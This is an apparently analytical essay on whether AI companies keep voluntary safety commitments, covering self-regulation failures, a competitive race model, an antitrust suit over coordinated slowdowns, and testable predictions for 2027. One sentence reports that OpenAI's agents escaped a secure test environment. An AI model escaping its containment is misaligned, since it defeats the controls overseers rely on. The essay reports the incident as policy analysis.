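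*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes three ways these programs fail. The worst companies may be the most eager to join, because membership improves their image (adverse selection). Members may do less after joining, because outsiders can't see the difference (moral hazard). And companies that stay out still benefit from the industry's better reputation (free riding). In 2003, Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade associations' programs in different industries and found that heavy polluters were more likely to join unless the program could expel members. The sample is small, but the result is what the model of rule-breaking would predict.

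AI companies show little sign of adverse selection so far. The first companies to sign the 2023 White House commitments scored better than those that followed. The Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral in summer 2026, and of these only xAI signed the 2026 accord. Expulsion would be hard to copy, however, because the accord has no membership organization to expel a company from. Even in chemicals, as Nash points out, a company can benefit from a trade association's lobbying without being a member. The government could give companies something to lose, for example by making compliance a condition of federal contracts.

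By 2002, after the criticism, the association had replaced Responsible Care's codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King writes that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the program. He also writes that effective programs tend to have impartial checks, a forum for writing new rules, and pressure from activists or the threat of regulation. This is encouraging for groups that grade AI companies, but the improvement took more than a decade.

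### The race problem

Companies that make safety promises are also competing with each other. Suppose each of two companies can either take the time its safety framework calls for or rush. The invented numbers below are one company's profits, in arbitrary units.

| | Competitor takes its time | Competitor rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company takes its time | 10 | 4 |
| Company rushes | 14 | 6 |

Each company earns more by rushing, whatever its competitor does, so both rush and earn 6 each, although each would earn 10 if both took their time. A penalty of more than 4 for rushing would make taking time the better choice, whatever the competitor does. The profits leave out the harm that rushing might do to everyone else, which is why the public has an interest in the outcome.

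Most scientists are in a different situation. Competition for jobs raises their gain from cheating (G) too, but a biologist who refuses to fabricate data does not usually make fraud more profitable for others. Anthropic's conditional promise, to follow its stricter industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that competitors are doing the same, could get both companies to 10. But each would need to verify what the other was doing, which is difficult while companies keep most of the evidence to themselves.

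In a July 2026 statement, employees of several leading companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research. The copy of the signatory list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 named or anonymous entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. The signatories are probably more worried than their colleagues, but they are describing a weakness in their own employers' promises. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sets out the related argument that the investors and computing providers who pay for training will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns.

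Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks competition can also spread responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his company's influence, but it is plausible, and other companies did publish frameworks soon after Anthropic. The effect should be strongest for practices that recruits can see and that cost little, and weakest for a long delay. Amodei himself now wants legislation that would include outside evaluators working inside companies and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

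### The lawsuit over slowing down

Companies could escape the race by agreeing to slow down together, but this may be illegal. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on a slower pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed that day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued on behalf of subscribers nationwide, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They argue that a subscription is worth less when rivals agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition.

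*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Public statements of support are not obviously an agreement, so the companies may well win. But the threat of a lawsuit discourages them from signing contracts with each other, which would be the hardest promises to rewrite because no company could change them on its own.

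The plaintiffs' worry is reasonable too, since companies that may legally agree on safety could use the opportunity to keep out newcomers. The Trump administration called a request for a broad antitrust exemption "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and an exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

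Others want a narrower solution. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks, and *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an attempt to legislate an exemption. Most contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed clearer guidance from regulators.

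The White House has shown that it can bring competitors together. Ferguson is a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the accord's deadlines with the six companies. Those deadlines concern auditors and committees, so they do not change the race to build more capable models.

### What soft law can do

Speed is the clearest advantage of soft law. The accord is two pages long, and the companies had agreed on dates for it within about ten weeks, while the detailed regulation under the American law on trial results took eleven years to produce its first deadline. AI is changing so quickly that a rule that takes eleven years to apply would be useless. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord in many ways a positive step toward a standard for self-regulation but thinks it leaves questions open. Texts agreed in a hurry also tend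 to be vague, and vague promises were the ones that had little effect on people's honesty.

Written promises also give insiders and journalists something to cite. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* mentions a tracker by the Midas Project that grades companies on the promises they made in Seoul in 2024. Anthropic got a B− and the other leading companies a C or worse. How much this helps depends on the wording of the promises and on access to evidence. Outsiders exposed the fabricated mileage data because anyone could download the file, but the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex ended in an argument over what OpenAI had meant.

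Insiders see more than outsiders, but they take a risk by speaking. Of the 1,134 people who signed the July statement, 267 signed anonymously, although it accused no company of breaking a promise. CSIS found whistleblower protections in most of the nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks it compared. New York lawmakers removed these protections from the final version of their law.

The strongest argument for soft law is that it can become binding law. Four duties appear in every framework that CSIS examined: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks of each model, and reduce those risks. Companies were already doing much of this, which made the duties easier to enact. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely. He signed SB 53 a year later.

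This route tends to turn into law only what companies already accept. Legislators in California and New York considered requiring outside evaluations, then dropped the idea. American research misconduct rules developed similarly, with a small enforceable core and everything else left to codes. Illinois is an exception because its new law requires outside evaluation.

A voluntary promise can also delay a law. Universities UK preferred the Concordat to more regulation, and Britain still has no national body that can check a university's investigation. According to the accord's text, its measures may eventually become law, but the White House wants federal legislation to override state AI laws that it considers burdensome, and it set up a task force in December 2025 to challenge them in court. If the threat of regulation keeps members of a voluntary program honest, as King suggests, a president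 who tells companies to police themselves weakens the program. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the voluntary system as eroding before governments have built a durable replacement.

### Predictions that could prove false

The record of science suggests that companies will keep promises that are specific, visible and easy to keep, and reword the ones that would force them to delay. The predictions below state this precisely enough to test. The probabilities are rough judgments, and the deadline is the end of 2027 unless stated otherwise.

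By the end of January 2027, at least five of the six signatories will probably have announced that they have hired an external auditor and formed an internal safety team (75%). Both are easy, and the White House is watching. The board meetings are less certain because the companies promised only to aim for them. By the end of February, at least one company will probably not have confirmed that its committee has met (70%).

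Audits without penalties should improve how companies measure and describe risks and get them to fix faults that are easy to fix, but should have much less effect on which models companies build. Probably no more than two of the six companies will have published a full report, including criticisms, by an auditor they hired under the accord (70%), because the accord sends the auditors' findings to a board committee. None will have said that it canceled a model, or delayed one by three months or more, because such an auditor found its controls inadequate (80%). Two or more companies doing so would be good evidence that audits can work on AI companies without an outside sanction.

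At least three of the six will probably have weakened a promise in their frameworks about pausing, security or testing before release (75%). A change counts as weakening if the new text permits something that would have broken the old one, which can be checked by comparing the frameworks clause by clause. Anthropic and xAI have already made such changes. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also gradually reversed bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. Promises to publish frameworks and reports should survive much better.

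Companies do sometimes hold back without any legal duty. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, when the model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. In September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time after its agents escaped a secure test environment. These are real sacrifices that a simple reading of the theoretical model would not predict. But Anthropic was limiting who could use a finished model, and OpenAI was responding to an embarrassing incident. There is only a 10% chance that any signatory will stop developing more capable models for three months or more because its own framework requires it. There is a 90% chance that Anthropic will not have announced that its competitors are doing enough for it to follow its full industry-wide recommendations.

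Nearly every company that SB 53 covers will probably publish a framework, because not publishing one is an obvious breach. California will probably not have fined any company for breaking its own framework (75%), partly because companies will write their legally enforceable frameworks more cautiously than their voluntary ones. Researchers could test whether companies write more cautiously by counting the firm promises in each company's two documents, starting with Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework and its Responsible Scaling Policy.

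The Illinois law offers a better test of whether compulsory outside evaluation changes conduct. Researchers would have to record what each company does before the evaluations begin and compare it with what the company does afterward, ideally alongside developers too small for the law to cover. Comparing Illinois with California would not work, because the largest companies release the same models in both states.
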